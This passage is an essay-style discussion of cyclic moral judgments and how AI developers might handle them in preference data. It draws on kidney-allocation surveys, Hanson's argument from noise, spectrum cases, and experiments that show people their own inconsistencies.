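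Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people's answers changed most when their own weights scored the two patients nearly equally. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since on one controversial question people took an average of 13.7 seconds over their unusual answers and 9.1 seconds over their usual ones. Random error is therefore a good explanation for cycles among close calls, but a poor one for cycles in which people are confident of every judgment.

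Some changes of answer are not errors. In Keswani and colleagues' survey, many people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the developer should prefer the late ones. A ranking fitted to both early and late answers might not represent what people thought at either time. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why people change their answers, even with two weeks of data.

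Order effects are easier to deal with, because developers can show each pair in both orders and average the results. Wording effects are harder, because there may be no neutral wording. Lemli and Landy got different answers about cancer treatments from two methods of asking, and there would be no reason to trust an average of the two.

People may also overlook a difference that matters, and their choices alone don't show whether they did so or the options were nearly equal. Xing suggests that response times could help. In an experiment he reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

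A slow answer to a moral question could also come from someone who has noticed everything and feels torn, so pointing out the difference and asking again is a more direct test. Just collecting more answers is inefficient. In Xing's model, if people pay half as much attention to a difference, it takes about four times as many answers to find out which option they would prefer on reflection.

### Disagreement between people

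Condorcet's three voters each had a consistent ranking, but their votes produced a cycle of two-thirds majorities. The same majorities would appear in a population where two thirds of people each held that cycle of preferences and everyone else held the reverse cycle. If each annotator answers only one question, a developer can't tell the two groups apart.

Raheja and Pochhi report, more generally, that when annotators differ, developers can't tell from pairwise comparisons what kinds of annotator there are. They conclude that developers need people to rank three or more answers. That would help developers find groups with different rankings, but it would also hide any cycles in one person's judgments, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. To find both, developers would have to ask each person about all three pairs of answers separately.

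If the cycle comes from pooling different people's judgments, nobody has made a mistake that a ranking could correct. Imposing a ranking means choosing whose view prevails, and a developer who describes the result as "what people prefer" hides that choice.

### Reasons and thresholds

Choices also don't show why people made them. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained how they would allocate a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature more importance at some levels than at others. Many simplified the choice by ignoring some features or counting how many features favoured each patient.

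A threshold can apply to each patient separately or to the difference between two patients, and the second kind can produce cycles. One person might ignore alcohol unless a patient had more than four drinks a day. This rule treats each patient the same in every comparison, so it fits a ranking. Another person might ignore any difference of less than three years in life gained and decide by the number of dependents instead. Suppose patient A would gain 14 years and has no dependents, B would gain 12 and has one, and C would gain 10 and has two. Like someone who follows Tversky's rule for gambles, she chooses in a cycle. She picks C over B and B over A because of their dependents, but A over C because A would gain four more years.

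An interviewer could discover the second rule by asking her why she made those choices. Her explanation would also help show whether the cycle is worth keeping. If she ignored a two-year difference only to make the choice easier, she should probably accept a correction, because two years of life matter to a patient and two such differences add up to four years. But someone who ignores headaches when a life is at stake may be following a principle, and a ranking that trades headaches against lives would override it.

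People's stated reasons can also change. Four of the 20 people changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they lacked confidence in some of their judgments.

### Letting people answer "neither"

Most surveys make people choose, which hides their doubt. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The first group had to pick a patient, while the second could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip for 30% of their answers.

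Splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients did not reproduce the results of the group without that option, though it should have if people flipped coins only when they thought the patients equally deserving. The more popular patient in each question received 83% of the choices in the group that had to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient received 77% when the flips were split evenly and 89% when they were left out. The researchers also describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when they could have one.

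In a spectrum of small steps, a large majority for one of two neighbouring options could consist mostly of people who would have said "neither" if they could. The cycle would then come largely from the form of the question, and a full ranking would create an order that people hadn't endorsed.

But a coin flip is an ambiguous answer. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision, and none fitted everybody. For 27% of the people who ever chose the coin, the best-fitting model was one in which they were undecided because the patients seemed nearly equal. For 21%, it was one in which they were undecided because both patients seemed very deserving. Some people may also choose the coin because they think it is fairer or want to avoid responsibility. A survey about which option is better would therefore need separate answers for "equally good", "neither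 is better" and "I would rather not decide". Slightly improving one option, as in the small-improvement argument, would help to distinguish the first two.

After all these tests, some people might still give the same circular answers, with reasons they are willing to defend. This would show that their judgments are settled but not that they are correct, because a confidently mistaken person would give the same answers. Whether betterness itself cycles depends on the philosophical arguments.

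### Hanson's argument from noise

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about Temkin's book, the economist Robin Hanson argues that we could not detect real moral cycles even if they existed. He compares them to alien spaceships. If one in a million people who look at clouds think they see a spaceship, and one in a billion really do, only 0.1% of the reports are genuine, and nobody could tell from the reports that any were.

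Hanson thinks moral intuitions are similarly unreliable because they vary with the culture, the person, the occasion and the wording. Even if betterness is transitive, this much error would produce circular judgments at about the rate we observe. Most judgments fit a ranking, which suggests that moral truth mostly does too. Hanson concludes that error is the best explanation of any particular cycle, and that policy analysts should go on assuming transitivity.

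In a note added to the Overcoming Bias post, he explains what he means by the general tendency. He says that if researchers asked people to compare randomly chosen options, such as charities, foods or films, and to say how likely their answers were to be wrong, a model of mostly transitive preferences plus error would explain the circular answers. He cites no study that did this, and a reader asked in the comments whether one exists.

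The kidney studies support part of Hanson's argument, since people contradict themselves often enough to produce many accidental cycles. The chatbot votes analysed earlier had only a small cyclic component, and chance could account for more than half of it. Hanson's advice is sensible for ordinary data like these.

Spectrum cases are different because philosophers choose the options for their structure. If a ranking were correct and people erred independently, with less than a 50% chance of error on every comparison, a large group's majorities would follow the ranking. If one person answered the same question 20 times, with an independent 20% chance of error each time, the chance that most of her answers would be wrong is less than 0.1%. Yet Temkin can say in advance which judgments will conflict, and by his estimate the great majority of his audiences make each of them. Random error would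 not explain this agreement, though a shared illusion might.

The general tendency towards transitivity doesn't settle whether these cyclic judgments are mistakes either, because exceptions to a pattern can be real. Almost all the lights in the night sky keep the same positions relative to one another, but a few are planets, which do move.

Reflection doesn't always remove the conflict. Temkin has worked on it for decades and still can't decide which claim to give up. But Norcross and Horta also reflected on it, and both gave up the end-to-end judgment. No experiment has shown how other people's judgments about a whole spectrum would change with more thought. Mistakes can also survive reflection, as when two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

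Hanson could therefore blame the cycles on bias instead of random error, but he would then need evidence of a particular bias, and the proposed biases affect different judgments. Voorhoeve's explanation, that people ignore small differences in intensity, gives a reason to doubt the judgments about each step, while Norcross's, that nobody can imagine millions of years with a hangnail, gives a reason to doubt the judgment comparing the two ends.

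### Which judgment to give up

This is the main difficulty with treating coherence as a correction. Suppose we know that the three judgments about the rescue service contain exactly one mistake. Three rankings would fix it:

| Judgment given up | Resulting ranking, best first | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the arms is better than saving the life | Life, fingers, arms | Ten thousand lost arms don't outweigh one death |
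| Saving the life is better than saving the fingers | Fingers, arms, life | Enough lost fingers outweigh a death |
| Saving the fingers is better than saving the arms | Arms, life, fingers | A thousand lost fingers don't outweigh one lost arm |

All three rankings are coherent, and each puts a different rescue first. For the pain spectrum, 26 rankings each contradict just one judgment. One is Norcross's, which puts the torture first, and the other 25 have a threshold. A developer who reports only that the trained model is consistent has not said which of these moral views it contains.

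One way to choose is to drop the judgment with the smallest majority. Suppose, as before, that 70% of people judge the arms better than the life, 60% judge the life better than the fingers, and 80% judge the fingers better than the arms. Dropping the 60% judgment puts the fingers first and the life last.

That rule works well if the cycle comes from random error, because the smallest majority is most likely to be wrong, but it works badly if people disagree for reasons. The 60% who put the life above the fingers may have thought hard about a difficult question, while the 80% who put the fingers above the arms may have looked at the numbers and never considered what it is like to live without an arm. If interviews showed this, the judgment with the largest majority should be dropped.

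In the earlier pain spectrum example, the end-to-end judgment had the largest majority, and each of the 25 steps had the same support, 73%. The rule would keep the end-to-end judgment and drop one of the steps, with no basis for choosing which. If the developer collected 100 answers for each step, chance would make some majorities larger than others, and the smallest would typically be about 64%. The ranking would then place the line between awful and bearable pain at that step only because of sampling chance.

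Using reasons to choose which judgment to reject doesn't guarantee agreement. Norcross and the supporters of a threshold have all thought carefully about the same cases and still disagree. But a developer who follows one of them, rather than a margin of four percentage points, can tell users which moral claim the model rejects and why, and users can argue with those reasons.

### Showing people their own contradictions

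Another way to locate the mistake is to ask the people who made it. Economists have tried this with choices between gambles. But according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a few experiments have tested whether people regard their violations of standard principles as mistakes.

In the best-known study, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered 110 people, mostly students, rules that would make some of their choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would get A over C. Of the participants, 83% wanted this rule and 11% wanted its opposite, which would give them C over A.

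Everyone then chose between gambles, and 43% of those who had wanted the transitivity rule broke it at least once. The researchers showed each conflict on one screen to these participants, who could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. In 66% of the 41 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule and kept their choices in 5%, and changed nothing in 17%. In the remaining 12%, they either gave up the rule and changed their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

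In 11 of the 22 conflicts with the opposite rule, participants gave up the rule and kept their choices. Nobody kept the rule and changed their choices to be consistent with it, so participants were not simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each of the six principles in the experiment. They found a clear tendency for people to revise their choices more for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases. These were transitivity and the principle that someone who chooses an option from three should still choose it when one of the others is removed. They confirmed the result for the second principle with 451 new participants, but didn't repeat the test for transitivity because too few people accept its opposite to give a useful comparison. They also cite experiments in which people kept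 violating a different principle, independence, after reading arguments for it. People evidently don't accept every principle economists recommend, so their acceptance of transitivity is more informative.

But gambles worth at most $30 are very different from judgments about torture. One participant said the inconsistent choices had been the hardest to make. Someone who barely prefers one gamble to another loses little by switching, but giving up a judgment about torture or death may require changing a moral view. The experiment also included only people who had already said they wanted to be transitive.

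More importantly, the reported figures show that people restored consistency, which takes changing only one of three circular choices, but not which choice they changed. In a moral experiment, which choice people changed would be the most interesting result. Researchers could show people their own circular answers about Rachels's nine headaches. If most gave up the end-to-end judgment, that would support Norcross's view that people make it carelessly. If different people gave up different steps, that would fit a threshold with no exact location. If many understood the conflict and kept every judgment, a developer would have less reason to call the cycle an error.

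The display itself could influence the result. If a screen listed eight steps and then an end-to-end judgment that contradicted them, that judgment would look like the odd one out. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which the type and source of feedback affected people's decisions about kidneys. Researchers would need to vary the layout and, like Nielsen and Rehbeck, make it as easy to keep the conflict as to resolve it.

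Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also confront people with their inconsistent choices, and treat the reconsidered choices as a better guide to what people want. A developer could do the same with moral judgments. Preference models normally learn from first answers, so the developer would have to pay the same annotators to reconsider theirs.

### Partial rankings and flagged cycles

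A developer who can't find the cause of a cycle does not have to publish a full ranking. The model could instead rank two options only when no cycle connects them. For example, if three rescues form a cycle and a fourth would save everyone the other three would save, nobody disputes that the fourth is best, so the model could put it first and leave the other three unranked relative to each other.

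This method fails for the pain spectrum because a single cycle connects all 26 outcomes, so it would rank none of them. Keeping only what the 26 least disruptive rankings have in common doesn't help either, because they don't all agree on any pair of outcomes. For example, Norcross's ranking puts F above T, but a ranking with a threshold between them puts T above F. To get a useful partial ranking, someone must first exclude some of the 26 rankings on moral grounds, for example by deciding that a year of torture is worse than any hangnail and that the threshold lies somewhere between J and P.

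Another option is to keep the ranking but flag its conflicts with the data. After training, a developer can compare each prediction with the recorded answers and list the pairs where the model contradicts a clear majority. For the models fitted to the pain spectrum earlier, the list would contain either the end-to-end judgment or all 25 steps, depending on how often the developer had asked about the two ends. Either list would warn users about a problem they couldn't see from the scores. But the check only works for pairs that people have compared, so a developer who never asked about torture and a hangnail would see no conflict.

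A flag doesn't identify the cause of a cycle, so the next step is to repeat the flagged questions with the options in both orders, which should remove most accidental cycles. Developers could then return the remaining cycles to the judges. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues suggest something similar for people who weigh many features and often change their answers. They suggest training the AI on these people's current preferences while pointing out their inconsistencies to them. If a judge sees the conflict and still stands by all three judgments, or answers "neither", the data should record that as information about her view.

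A hospital still has to decide who gets a kidney when only one is available. It could draw lots, follow a randomised policy or have a committee settle flagged cases. With any of these methods, patients could see that the data had not settled the question.

Language models would also have to learn to report such conflicts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dilemmas about who should get a kidney. In one set of 14 dilemmas, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. Some gap is natural, because this compares many people with one model at a time. But the models also seldom chose a coin flip when the prompt allowed it, even in cases where people often did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but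 still not in the same cases as people.
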